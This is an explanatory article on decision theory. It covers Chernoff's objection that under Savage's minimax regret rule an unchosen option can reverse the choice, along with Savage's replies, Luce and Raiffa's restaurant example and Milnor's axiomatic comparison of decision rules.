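# Chernoff's objection to minimax regret: how an unchosen option can reverse the choice

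## Minimax regret and a payoff table in which it reverses

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when the decision maker can list what might happen but has no probabilities for it. The decision maker works out how far each option's result would fall short of the best available result in each case, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proposed the rule in 1951. Econometricians still use it, as do planners of flood defences and electricity supply.

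Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice from one of the old options to another, even though the new option is not chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff published this as an objection in 1954, and decision theorists have disagreed since about how much it matters.

An option is something the decision maker can choose; older writers call it an "act" or "strategy". A state is a way the world might be, outside the decision maker's control. The menu is the set of options available in a problem. Each option has a payoff in each state. Payoffs here are utilities, numbers that represent how much the decision maker values a result, on a scale where the sizes of differences can be compared. A decision under ignorance is one in which the decision maker knows the possible states but has no probabilities for them.

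### From worst payoff to worst regret

Savage intended minimax regret as a correction to the rule of Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. Wald had recommended the option whose worst payoff is highest, a rule now called maximin payoff. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) calls Wald's version "utterly untenable" for statistics and gives an example. A person about to use a ladder suspects that it may be dangerously defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1, whatever the old ladder's condition. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because of the injury. The worst payoff is −1 for replacing the ladder and −10 for using it, so a person following Wald's rule would replace it.

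That is sensible, but suppose the person can first test the ladder for free. If the ladder is defective, no plan can yield more than −1. Any plan that keeps the ladder after a good test result will yield less than −1 on average in that state, provided the test has even a slight chance of passing a defective ladder. Under Wald's rule, the person therefore throws the ladder away no matter how strongly the test suggests that it is sound.

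Comparing shortfalls gives a different answer. Throwing away a sound ladder forgoes 2 units (−1 instead of 1), and using a defective one forgoes 9 (−10 instead of −1). With no test available, 2 is the smaller shortfall, so the ladder is still thrown away. If there is a test that errs one time in ten, whatever the ladder's condition, acting on its result has an expected shortfall of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Both are below 2, so under Savage's rule the choice is to act on the test result.

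The defect also appears outside ladders. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, points out that under maximin payoff the choice between two treatments does not depend on the data from a randomized trial of them, while under minimax regret, in common balanced designs, the rule is close to choosing the treatment that did better in the trial.

Another reason for the change, unrelated to evidence, concerns states in which the choice makes little difference. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a disaster state in which all the options do about equally badly. Wald's rule bases the choice on the tiny differences within that state, while minimax regret gives the state little weight because the shortfalls there are small. The paper also reports a simulation with two equally likely states and three options whose costs were random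 numbers between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3286 under minimax regret and 0.3429 under the worst-cost rule, which is a modest gain in an artificial set-up.

In symbols, let $M$ be the menu and $u(a,s)$ the payoff of option $a$ in state $s$. The regret of $a$ in $s$ is

$$r_M(a,s)=\max_{b\in M}u(b,s)-u(a,s),$$

and minimax regret picks the option for which the largest value of $r_M(a,s)$ over all states is smallest. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use the same definition for statistical procedures, with expected payoffs in place of single ones. Savage himself called the quantity "loss". He thought "regret" too charged with emotion, and liable to suggest that the decision maker must find out afterwards what the choice cost. Someone who throws a ladder away may never learn that it was sound.

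The trouble comes from regret's dependence on the available options, which the subscript $M$ marks. An option's regret in a state is measured against the best payoff available in that state. Adding a new option can raise that best payoff, which changes the regret of the other options even though their own payoffs stay the same.

### Two options, then three

This example has two states. Option Q pays 12 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, and option R pays 8 and 12. A third option, F, pays 0 and 16. The table gives the regrets before and after F is added.

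| Option | Payoffs | Regrets, menu {Q, R} | Largest | Regrets, menu {Q, R, F} | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 12, 9 | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 7 | 7 |
| R | 8, 12 | 4, 0 | 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| F | 0, 16 | – | – | 12, 0 | 12 |

Minimax regret selects Q when the only options are Q and R, but adding F changes the choice to R, even though F ranks last by a wide margin.

This breaks the contraction condition, which requires that an option a rule picks from a menu also be its pick from any smaller menu containing that option. Minimax regret picks R from {Q, R, F} but rejects it from {Q, R}. The condition is also called Chernoff's condition and, after the economist Amartya Sen, property alpha. Many writers also call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", though that label covers several different conditions. Lim and Park, for example, use it to mean that when a menu grows, the rule must choose,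 from among the old options, either exactly those it chose before or none.

The two-option menus make the result stranger. Between Q and R, Q's largest regret is 3 and R's is 4, so the rule picks Q. Between Q and F, the best payoffs are 12 and 16, so Q's largest regret is 7 and F's is 12, and the rule picks Q again. Between R and F, the best payoffs are 8 and 16, so R's largest regret is 4 and F's is 8, and the rule picks R. These pairwise choices consistently rank Q first, R second and F third, yet the rule picks R when all three are available.

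Anderson and Zachary note that pairwise choices under minimax regret can form a cycle instead of a ranking. Three options over three states are enough to show this: (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Each option beats the next, and the last beats the first, with a largest regret of 1 against 2 in each comparison. The Q, R, F table has no such cycle, so eliminating cycles would not by itself prevent the reversal.

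A rule that behaves like this cannot be following one fixed preference order. Sen showed, as *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) recounts, that choosing by a single preference relation between pairs is equivalent to satisfying both the contraction condition and a companion condition about menus that grow. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, give a game-theoretic example in which a player, Ida, has four actions and believes only that her opponent will make a certain move with a probability of at least 0.25. When she minimizes her largest expected regret, she is indifferent among three of the actions, u, m and c. Without u, she picks only c, although nothing about m or c has changed. No preference order can represent that pattern, so Galeazzi and Marti describe players by choice functions, which specify separately what a player would pick from each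 menu.

### Why the choice moves

Adding F raises the best payoff in state 2 from 12 to 16, so every old option's regret in that state rises by 4. Q's largest regret was already in state 2, and it rises from 3 to 7. R's regret in state 2 rises from 0 to 4, which equals its regret in state 1, so its largest regret stays at 4. The equal increase reverses the order of Q and R because the rule compares only each option's largest regret.

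A rule that scores each option only on its own payoffs cannot produce this reversal. Maximin, for example, prefers Q to R with or without F, because Q's worst payoff is 9 and R's is 8 in both cases.

Any F that pays 16 in state 2 and less than 8 in state 1 has the same effect, since its largest regret is then above 4 and the rule does not choose it. The effect does depend on what F pays in state 2. If F pays 0 in state 1 and $y$ in state 2, with $y$ at least 12, then Q's largest regret is $y-9$ and F's is 12. R's is 4 for $y$ up to 16, and $y-12$ above that. The rule therefore picks Q for $y$ below 13, R for $y$ between 13 and 24, and F for $y$ above 24, with ties at 13 and 24. When $y$ is between 13 and 24, adding F changes the choice from Q to R even though F is not chosen.

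If $y$ is 12 or less, F changes nothing. The same is true of any added option that is not strictly best in any state, because the best payoff in each state stays the same, and so do the regrets of the old options. Minimax regret therefore satisfies restricted independence, a weaker condition than the contraction condition. Restricted independence says that adding such an option must not change the choice among the old ones. Lim and Park include it among the axioms from which they derive their own version of the rule.

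The new option may still be the one chosen. A third option, S, that pays 10.5 in both states is best in neither, so adding it leaves the largest regrets of Q and R at 3 and 4. The largest regret of S is only 1.5, so the rule picks S.

Restricted independence also rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers come to favour a product because a plainly inferior version of it has appeared beside it. An option that is no better than some rival in any state cannot be strictly best in any state, so, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) observes, decoys of this kind never affect the minimax regret choice. F is not a decoy because, although minimax regret ranks it poorly, its payoff in state 2 is far higher than any other option's.

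### Letting a coin decide

Wald and Savage both allowed the decision maker to choose at random with set probabilities, which Savage called a "mixed act". Randomizing can lower the largest expected regret. Savage's simplest case is an even-money bet of 1 unit on an event of unknown probability. Taking the bet risks a regret of 1 if it loses, and refusing it risks a regret of 1 if it would have won. Flipping a fair coin to decide whether to bet makes the expected regret one half whether or not the event occurs. This raises the question of whether the reversal still occurs when mixed acts are allowed.

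Allowing mixtures does not change the best payoff in any state, because a mixture's payoff is an average of payoffs already on the menu. Its regret is the same average of the regrets in the table. If the decision maker chooses from the menu {Q, R}, picking Q with probability $p$ and R otherwise, the expected regret is $4(1-p)$ in state 1 and $3p$ in state 2. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $p=4/7$. So under the rule, the decision maker picks Q with probability 4/7 and R with probability 3/7, for a largest expected regret of 12/7, or about 1.7.

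With F on the menu, the rule picks R with certainty. If state 1 has weight 2/5 and state 2 has weight 3/5, the average regrets are 4.2 for Q, 4 for R and 4.8 for F. Any mixture that gives Q or F some probability therefore averages more than 4, so its expected regret exceeds 4 in at least one state. R's regret never exceeds 4. Adding F thus lowers Q's probability from 4/7 to zero, although F also gets zero probability.

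Randomizing makes the shift from Q to R gradual. As $y$ rises from 12 to 16, Q's probability falls steadily according to $(16-y)/7$, whereas the unrandomized rule switches from Q to R at 13. Above 16, F receives some probability, and above 18 the rule mixes only Q and F. The range in which F alters the choice without receiving any probability is therefore narrower, from just above 12 to 16.

### Savage's general construction

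Savage gives a graphical method for such cases in section 13.5 of *The Foundations of Statistics*. The horizontal axis shows the weight on state 1, from 0 to 1, with the rest of the weight on state 2. Each option is a straight line whose height is its weighted average regret, so the left end shows its regret in state 2 and the right end its regret in state 1. The weights are a device for calculation, and Savage saw no convincing way to interpret them. The lowest line at each point of the axis forms a boundary. By a theorem of John von Neumann's, the height of the boundary's peak is the smallest maximum regret that randomizing can guarantee, and the rule uses only options whose lines pass through the peak.

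For {Q, R}, Q's line falls from 3 to 0 while R's rises from 0 to 4, and they cross at a height of 12/7. Option F is then added, which beats the old best payoff in state 2 by 4 and falls short of the old best in state 1 by 12. The surplus in state 2 raises the left end of every old line by 4. R's line, which sloped upwards, becomes level at 4, and that level stretch is now the top of the boundary. The shortfall in state 1 makes F's line steep, which keeps F from being chosen.

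Savage points out that the surplus and the shortfall can take any positive values, whatever the old menu is. A surplus of the right size will level any line that slopes upwards. If the levelled line is also the lowest somewhere along the axis, a large enough shortfall makes that line's option the only choice.

Savage claims something stronger than the Q, R, F table shows. On the larger menu, the rule may use neither the new option nor any option that it used before. This cannot happen with Q and R alone, because the randomized choice already uses both. It can happen once S, the option that pays 10.5 in both states, is back on the menu. From {Q, R, S} the rule picks S for certain, even with randomizing allowed, and R has the largest maximum regret of the three. When F is added, the largest regrets become 7 for Q, 5.5 for S, 4 for R and 12 for F. The rule now picks R for certain, and no mixture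 does better. Savage adds that with more options on the old menu, such a complete switch can occur over whole ranges of the surplus and the shortfall.

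## The butcher's customer: Chernoff's objection and Savage's reply

Chernoff found the reversal while working for the Cowles Commission, a mathematical economics research group in Chicago. He had joined it in 1948 after a doctorate under Wald, and he described the episode to John Bather in *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (1996). Savage believed that minimax regret settled how to choose when no option is best in every state, and Chernoff at first agreed. Then he tried the rule on small examples and found that it could pick a from the menu a, b, c, d but pick b once d became unavailable, which is the Q, R, F reversal in the opposite direction.

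Chernoff took the example to Savage in 1949. By his account, Savage argued for a while that it proved how good minimax regret was, then agreed that the rule was wrong. Savage suggested that they look instead at the work of Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Shortly afterwards their colleague Herman Rubin wrote a two-page argument that any coherent procedure must be Bayesian, meaning that it maximizes expected payoff under some set of probabilities. Chernoff could no longer find his copy of the argument when he told the story.

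Chernoff listed the principles that he thought an objective rule should satisfy, and found that they contradicted one another. He wrote this up as a discussion paper for the Commission but held off journal publication for several years, hoping that the issue would be resolved in time. *Econometrica* published it in 1954. Leonid Hurwicz had already cited the discussion paper in 1951 as the source of the axioms for his own rule, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Boot (1965), in *Decision criteria*, still cites the mimeographed version, "Remarks on Rational Selection of a Decision Function".

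### Arrow's condition is a different one

Chernoff told Bather that minimax regret violated Kenneth Arrow's principle of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow, another colleague at the Commission, had just proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including independence. Arrow's independence condition differs from the contraction condition.

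Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states Arrow's condition for a group whose members each assign utilities to a fixed set of alternatives. If some members change their minds only about alternatives outside a given subset, the group's ranking within that subset must stay the same. Arrow's condition therefore concerns changes of opinion, unlike the contraction condition, which concerns changes in which alternatives are available.

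A method can meet either condition and break the other. Suppose five people rank plans x, y and z, giving 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three of them rank the plans x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x, so y wins by 7 points to x's 6. If those two now move z to last place, x gets 8 points and wins. This breaks Arrow's condition, because nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The method still meets the contraction condition if people award the points before they learn which plans are available, because withdrawing z then doesn't change the scores of x and y.

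When only Q and R are available, the minimax regret choice between them depends only on their payoffs, not on what F would pay if it were available. The rule therefore meets the natural counterpart of Arrow's condition for choices from a menu, and Arrow's theorem does not support Chernoff's objection.

### The list of requirements

Maskin presents Chernoff's result as a theorem with seven requirements. A rule may pick several options if they tie.

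- An option picked from a menu is still picked when others are removed (the contraction condition).
- When a menu grows, an option that was picked before may drop out only if the rule picks one of the new options.
- If the rule picks an option, it also picks any other option on the menu that is at least as good in every state.
- The rule never picks an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some state.
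- Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state does not change the choice.
- If the rule picks two options, and an even-chance mixture of them is on the menu, it picks the mixture too.
- The names of the states and options make no difference.

Only the equal-weights rule, which picks the option with the highest average payoff, meets all seven. Chernoff combined the first two into a single postulate, and minimax regret breaks both parts. When F is added to a menu of Q and R, minimax regret drops Q without picking F, and it picks R, which it had rejected on the smaller menu.

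Maximin payoff fails the requirement about adding a constant. It ranks Q (12, 9) above R (8, 12), but if both options pay 10 more in state 1, Q becomes (22, 9), R becomes (18, 12), and the ranking reverses. The argument for the requirement is that a person's choice can't affect a payment that depends only on the state. In Savage's example, a person guesses the denomination of a coin and also pays a tax or receives a bonus, depending on the coin. The tax and bonus cancel out of the regrets because they are the same for every guess.

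Part of the proof shows that two options with the same total must tie. For example, (12, 8) and (9, 11) both total 20. Subtracting 9 from both payoffs in state 1 and 8 from both in state 2 leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). Swapping the names of the states turns each of these into the other, so a rule that ignores the names must pick both. The original options therefore tie, as they do under equal weighting.

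The requirement about mixtures is also needed. Without it, a rule could pick every undominated option, which would satisfy the other six requirements but often leave the decision maker with most of the menu. From (4, 0), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 3), that rule picks all but (2, 2). This violates the mixture requirement, because (2, 2) is the even mixture of (4, 0) and (0, 4), both of which the rule picks.

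Equal weighting has its own weakness, since the choice depends on how finely the decision maker divides the states. With two states, Q averages 10.5 and R averages 10, so the rule picks Q. If the decision maker splits state 2 into two states with the same payoffs, Q averages 10 over the three states and R about 10.7, so the rule picks R. Maskin considers requiring that such a split make no difference, and writes that this requirement captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any of the others. No rule satisfies both this requirement and the other seven.

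Chernoff later recalled that no rule met all his requirements, and that when he dropped one, only equal weighting met the rest. He did not say which one he dropped, though the requirement about splitting states would fit. He concluded that there could be no objective way of doing science.

The result depends on Chernoff's axioms. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, notes that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote an influential textbook on games and decisions, criticized these axioms and a similar set by the mathematician John Milnor. Sinn finds these axioms technical and derives equal weighting from two others. He assumes that the decision maker can rank the options and that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize leaves the lottery equally good.

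Q illustrates Sinn's argument. Someone with no idea which state is likelier must be indifferent between (12, 9) and (9, 12). They must then be indifferent between Q and a fair coin toss that gives them one of the two. That toss offers an even chance of 12 or 9 in either state, so Q is worth the same as an ordinary gamble with those odds.

He also answers the splitting problem by assigning weights one division at a time. If state 2 has two parts, state 1 keeps a weight of one half and each part gets a quarter, so Q still ranks first. This works only if there is a reason to distinguish states 1 and 2 before dividing state 2. Someone who starts with three states and treats them equally will give each a weight of one third and choose R.

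### Why there is no "best" option

Savage replied to Chernoff in *The Foundations of Statistics*, published the same year as Chernoff's *Econometrica* paper. He imagined a customer telling the butcher that, because there is goose, he will take duck instead of chicken or ham. The customer does not want the goose, and its availability gives him no information about the other meats. Savage agreed that this would be absurd if the customer were trying to pick the best meat, and that minimax regret therefore cannot be a rule for picking the best option.

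Calling an option best means placing it at the top of a ranking, and a rule that breaks the contraction condition cannot be following a ranking. For example, no ranking fits the choices that minimax regret makes among these three options over three states: A = (3, 3, 0), B = (1, 4, 1) and C = (2, 2, 2).

| Menu | Largest regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A 1, B 2 | A |
| {B, C} | B 1, C 2 | B |
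| {A, C} | A 2, C 1 | C |
| {A, B, C} | A 2, B 2, C 2 | all three tie |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so none of them can be at the top of a ranking. The tie on the full menu does not resolve this, because the contraction condition would then require a tie in every pair. Someone who compared the options two at a time would end up with whichever they left until last. If they began with A and B, they would keep A and then switch to C, but if they began with B and C, they would keep B and then switch to A.

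Randomizing does not remove the problem. In each pair, the rule now gives the winner a probability of 2/3 and the loser 1/3. With all three options available, it gives each 1/3. Adding C therefore changes the odds between A and B from 2:1 to even.

Savage saw no easy way for an opponent of personal probabilities to repair this. Chernoff had pointed out that a way of choosing that avoids the reversal amounts to a ranking of options. Savage added that such a ranking should respect his sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share in some state should not affect the choice between them. A ranking that respects the principle practically defines a set of personal probabilities. Wald's rule ranks options without probabilities, but it violates the principle. It ranks (0, 5) and (0, 3) equally but ranks (10, 5) above (10, 3), although only the shared payoff has changed.

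### The rule-of-thumb answer

Savage gave up the claim that minimax regret finds the best option, but he wrote that the objection was "not so devastating to the rule as might at first appear". He said nobody he knew had claimed that the rule finds the best option. People used it as a rule of thumb where they had no workable idea of "best", either because they rejected personal probabilities or because their own were too vague.

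Savage thought the rule acceptable mainly when the largest regret of the chosen option is small compared with that of other serious candidates. If a friend with a tip from his broker recommends something else, the decision maker can reply that the chosen option cannot lose more than this small amount. Savage expected such cases to be common because evidence is often cheap. In the ladder example, the free test cut the largest regret from 2 to 0.9.

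In such cases the reversal can do little harm. Suppose the rule's pick from the longer menu is an old option with a largest regret of 4. Its payoff is then at most 4 below that of the best old option in any state. The earlier pick is also within 4 of the best old option, because its largest regret on the shorter menu was no greater than that of any other option there. The payoffs of the two picks therefore differ by at most 4 in any state. For Q and R, they differ by 4 in state 1 and by 3 in state 2. Had the largest regret been 0.01, switching from one pick to the other would have lowered the payoff by at most 0.01.

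Savage's answer is much weaker when the largest regret is not small. His own example is an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The minimax regret choice is to toss a coin, as it is for any even-money bet, which gives an expected regret of half the stake. Yet almost anyone would have thought it wise to bet against obsolescence. A rule of thumb also has to be usable, and Savage's answer does not help someone who is choosing between Q and R but does not know whether F belongs on the menu.

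### The banquet committee

Savage went further for groups and argued that the reversal can be reasonable. In his model, the members of a group want the same things but hold different beliefs, like jurors who disagree about the facts. Each member has an expected payoff for each option, and the member's regret for an option is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the member's favorite. The group picks the option that minimizes the largest regret of any member. Savage's example is a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is available, and compromises on duck.

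Chicken, duck and goose can take the payoffs of Q, R and F, with two members in place of the two states. Both members want to please the guests but disagree about what the guests will like. The first expects payoffs of 12 from chicken, 8 from duck and 0 from goose, and the second expects 9, 12 and 16. Without goose, the second member would give up 3 by accepting chicken and the first would give up 4 by accepting duck, so they settle on chicken. Once goose is available, the second member would give up 7 instead of 3 by accepting chicken, while each member would give up 4 by accepting duck, so duck now looks like the fairer compromise.

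A difficulty remains even here, because the second member prefers duck to chicken and so has a reason to mention goose without expecting to get it. Savage acknowledged the related problem that members might lie about their beliefs to influence the result. He also called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion held by one member counts as much as the same opinion held by twenty.

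The defence works best when the largest regret is small, as it does for individuals. Savage describes two people, Peter and Paul, who must place a joint bet of 1 unit on which side won a vote. Peter is certain that it was 55% to 45% in favour, and Paul is certain that it was 55% to 45% against. Without evidence, they cannot get the largest regret below 0.5. If they agree to draw a random sample of 1,001 ballots and bet on the side with the majority in it, the largest regret falls to about 0.0008. Each expects the sample to prove him right, so both can accept the plan.

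The committee example shows that a reversal can make sense for a group, but it gives a lone decision maker no reason to accept one. The butcher's customer has nobody to compromise with. A state in which he would have done better with goose is only a possibility, not a person who is owed fair treatment. Savage described the identity of the formulas for individuals and groups as "really only a pun, though a fruitful one".

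### Savage's change of mind

The 1954 book therefore only partly supports Chernoff's memory that Savage gave in. Savage had conceded that the rule does not select the best option, and he wrote that his heart was no longer in the attempt to do without personal probabilities. But he still defended minimax regret as a practical device. The committee example may partly reflect his first response to Chernoff, which was that the reversal counted in the rule's favour.

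He moved further away from it over the next few years. In a 1959 lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), he said that when he wrote the book he had expected personal probability to better justify existing statistical methods without greatly changing them. He now thought it could lead to important new methods. He said that, in principle, one solves every decision problem by maximizing expected payoff under one's current probabilities. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* likewise attributes his turn to new methods to his realization that he could not put traditional statistics on a personalist footing.

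In his 1971 preface to the second edition of his book, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the older statistics, which he thought could succeed only approximately and by accident. He based this verdict on the theory of personal probability as a whole and did not mention Chernoff's example.

Chernoff agreed with him only in part. He told Bather that the Bayesian position had won on philosophical foundations, but that people cannot carry out the procedure it requires. He still considered himself a frequentist, mainly because he could not see where the initial probabilities were supposed to come from.

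## The restaurant diner and the comparison of rules by axioms

Many readers met Chernoff's objection in *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook of game theory. In a game, a player is uncertain only about what the other players will do, and can reason about what they want. In Chapter 13, *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) turn to uncertainty about states of the world, where there are no motives to reason about. They repeat three objections that Chernoff had made to minimax regret.

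Chernoff's first objection was that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret. A drop in utility from 11 to 9 may not feel as bad as a drop from 5 to 3. This objection matters only if regret is a feeling. If regret is just forgone utility, on a scale derived from choices among lotteries, the two drops are equal by definition.

Chernoff also objected that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. Suppose three options have payoffs X = (0.1, 0), Y = (0, 9) and Z = (10, −2) in states 1 and 2. Their largest regrets are 9.9, 10 and 11, so without randomizing the rule picks X, even though X beats Y by only 0.1 in state 1 and trails it by 9 in state 2. If Z is unavailable, the largest regrets are 9 for X and 0.1 for Y, and the rule picks Y. With only two options, each one's largest regret is the other's biggest lead over it, so the rule never picks an option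 with a tiny lead over one with a large lead. The second objection therefore depends on a third option, which makes it a case of the third objection, that an unchosen option can reverse the choice.

### Four grades of independence

Luce and Raiffa split independence into several axioms of increasing strength.

- Axiom 6: adding options makes no difference to which old options the rule picks, provided that each new option is no better in any state than some particular old one.
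- Axiom 7: an option that the rule rejects cannot become its pick when new options arrive. This is the contraction condition, stated in terms of growing menus.
- Axiom 7′: in addition, an old pick may drop out only if the rule picks one of the new options.
- Axiom 7″: in addition, the old picks must all stay or all drop out.

Maskin identifies Axiom 7′ with the postulate that Chernoff used. Axiom 7″ excludes even the rule that picks every undominated option. From (4, 0) and (0, 4), that rule picks both. If (5, 0) is added, it drops (4, 0) and keeps (0, 4), which Axiom 7′ allows but Axiom 7″ forbids.

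Minimax regret satisfies Axiom 6, which rules out the decoy effect. The Q, R, F reversal shows that it violates Axiom 7 and therefore the two stronger versions.

### The diner's change of mind

Luce and Raiffa then describe a man who walks into an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. In a good restaurant he would have the steak, but he has doubts about this one, so he orders the salmon. The waiter returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because, in his experience, only good restaurants serve them.

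Some invented payoffs show why this is reasonable. Suppose salmon is worth 6 to him from a good kitchen and 5 from a bad one, steak is worth 10 or 0, and frog's legs are worth 1 in either case. If he thinks a good kitchen is as likely as a bad one, the expected payoff is 5.5 for salmon and 5 for steak. If the news about frog's legs raises the probability of a good kitchen to 0.7, the expected payoff is 5.7 for salmon and 7 for steak. Steak is now the better choice because he thinks better of the kitchen, although the payoffs of the two dishes are the same as before.

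Luce and Raiffa conclude that independence axioms assume that new options do not change the decision maker's information about the states. If new options do carry information, the remedy is to redefine the states so that the list of available options gives no information about which state is true. The diner example therefore limits where the contraction condition applies, but does not count against it within those limits.

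This does not excuse minimax regret, because the addition of F is no evidence about whether state 1 or state 2 holds. Even if it were, the rule could use the evidence only to rule out a state, since it has no probabilities to revise. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the third option is offered, regardless of the state, and the decision maker knows this. Frog's legs would then be no evidence about the kitchen, so the diner would stay with salmon, but a follower of minimax regret would still choose Q or R depending on the coin toss.

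The diner departs further from independence than minimax regret does in one respect. Frog's legs are worse than salmon in both states, so his switch violates even Axiom 6. With the payoffs above, the largest regret is 4 for salmon and 5 for steak, whether or not frog's legs are available, so a diner who used minimax regret and learned nothing from the list would order salmon both times.

### Milnor's axioms

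The mathematician John Milnor had already compared the main rules axiom by axiom in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951). He wrote it as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and published it in 1954. At the time of the memorandum, he had recently finished his undergraduate degree and was starting a doctorate on knots, according to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*.

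His four rules were equal weights, maximin payoff, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule, which scores an option by a fixed weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. All four meet six of his axioms:

- The rule ranks the options on each menu, with ties allowed.
- The names of the options and states make no difference.
- An option that is better than another in every state ranks above it.
- If one option ranks at least as high as another in a series of tables whose payoffs approach a limit, it does so in the limiting table too.
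- Changing the zero point or the unit of the utility scale makes no difference.
- Adding an option that is strictly best in no state leaves the ranking of the old ones alone (restricted independence).

The first axiom requires only a ranking of the options within each menu. Minimax regret satisfies it by ranking the options by their largest regret, although the order of two options may change from one menu to another.

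The other four axioms separate the rules. The Hurwicz column assumes that the best and worst payoffs both get some weight.

| Axiom | Equal weights | Maximin payoff | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding any option leaves the ranking of the old ones alone (full independence) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing (the bonus axiom) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
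| Listing a state twice changes nothing (the repeated-state axiom) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An even mixture of two tied options is at least as good as either (the mixture axiom) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No rule can have "yes" in every row. Milnor proved, and Maskin restates, that equal weights is the only rule that satisfies full independence, the bonus axiom and three basic requirements: it ranks the options, ignores names and prefers an option that is better in every state. Equal weights fails the repeated-state axiom, so any rule that meets the basic requirements must fail at least one of full independence, the bonus axiom and the repeated-state axiom. Equal weights, maximin payoff and minimax regret each fail only one of these three axioms.

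### What each rule costs

The options Q = (12, 9) and R = (8, 12) are enough to show all three failures. The Hurwicz rule here gives the best payoff a weight of 0.3 and the worst a weight of 0.7.

| Problem | Equal weights | Maximin payoff | Hurwicz (0.3) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and R alone | Q | Q | Q | Q |
| State 2 listed twice | R | Q | Q | Q |
| Both options pay 10 more in state 1 | Q | R | R | Q |
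| F = (0, 16) added | Q | Q | Q | R |

Listing state 2 twice changes only the description of the problem. The bonus changes how much the decision maker will receive, but by the same amount for either choice. Only adding F changes the options available, so minimax regret at least responds to a real difference in the choice problem. Chernoff and the rule's defenders disagree about whether that difference should matter to somebody who will not take F.

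Like maximin, the Hurwicz rule can reverse its choice when both options receive the same bonus in one state. With a weight of 0.3 on the best payoff, Q scores 9.9 and R 9.2 before the bonus in state 1, and Q scores 12.9 and R 13.8 after it. A higher weight does not solve the problem. If the weight is above 4/7, the bonus in state 1 no longer reverses the choice, but a bonus of 10 in state 2 does. Between 3/7 and 4/7, no bonus reverses the choice between Q and R, though bonuses can still reverse choices between other options.

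The Hurwicz rule also considers only an option's best and worst payoffs. Whatever the weight, it ranks (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10) equally, although the second is never worse and its payoff is 8 higher in the middle state. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes weighting every payoff according to its rank, from worst to best. If all the weights are above zero, the second option ranks higher. However, this rule violates the repeated-state axiom, since listing a state twice changes which payoffs occupy which ranks.

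### Why restricted independence is enough for regret

Milnor also showed that minimax regret is the only rule that meets all his axioms once restricted independence replaces full independence. He started from his proof for maximin payoff.

The options (8, 12) and (12, 8) tie because the names of the states make no difference. Listing the first state twice turns them into (8, 8, 12) and (12, 12, 8), which must also tie. Reordering the states of the second gives (8, 12, 12), so (8, 8, 12) ties with (8, 12, 12). Any option (8, x, 12) with x between 8 and 12 ranks between these two, so it must tie with both. Therefore only the best and worst payoffs can matter. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* uses this argument to explain a theorem of Hurwicz's.

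The mixture axiom then makes the best payoff irrelevant. The options (8, 8, 12) and (8, 12, 8) tie, so their even mixture, (8, 10, 10), must be at least as good as either. An option with extremes of 8 and 12 is therefore no better than one with extremes of 8 and 10. Repeating the step lowers the upper figure to 9, then 8.5, and so on towards 8. In the limit, an option with a worst payoff of 8 is worth no more than a certain 8, and it cannot be worth less. Only the worst payoff counts, which is the maximin payoff rule. The Hurwicz rule avoids this conclusion by violating the mixture axiom. It scores (8, 10, 10) below (8, 8, 12) because the best payoff is lower and the worst is the same.

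The maximin proof needs full independence because it compares options by adding others to the menu. For minimax regret, the bonus axiom makes a weaker condition, restricted independence, sufficient. The axiom allows the decision maker to subtract the best available payoff in each state from every payoff in that state. Q and R become (0, −3) and (−4, 0), which are their regrets with a minus sign, and the best payoff in each state is now 0. Restricted independence allows adding any option with no payoff above 0 to this table, and the maximin proof needs to add only such options. So the rule must pick the option whose worst entry is highest, which is the one whose largest regret is smallest.

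With F on the menu, the amount to subtract in state 2 is 16 instead of 12, which gives a different table. Restricted independence does not require the two tables to rank the original options the same way, because F is strictly best in state 2. The axioms therefore allow adding F to reverse the choice.

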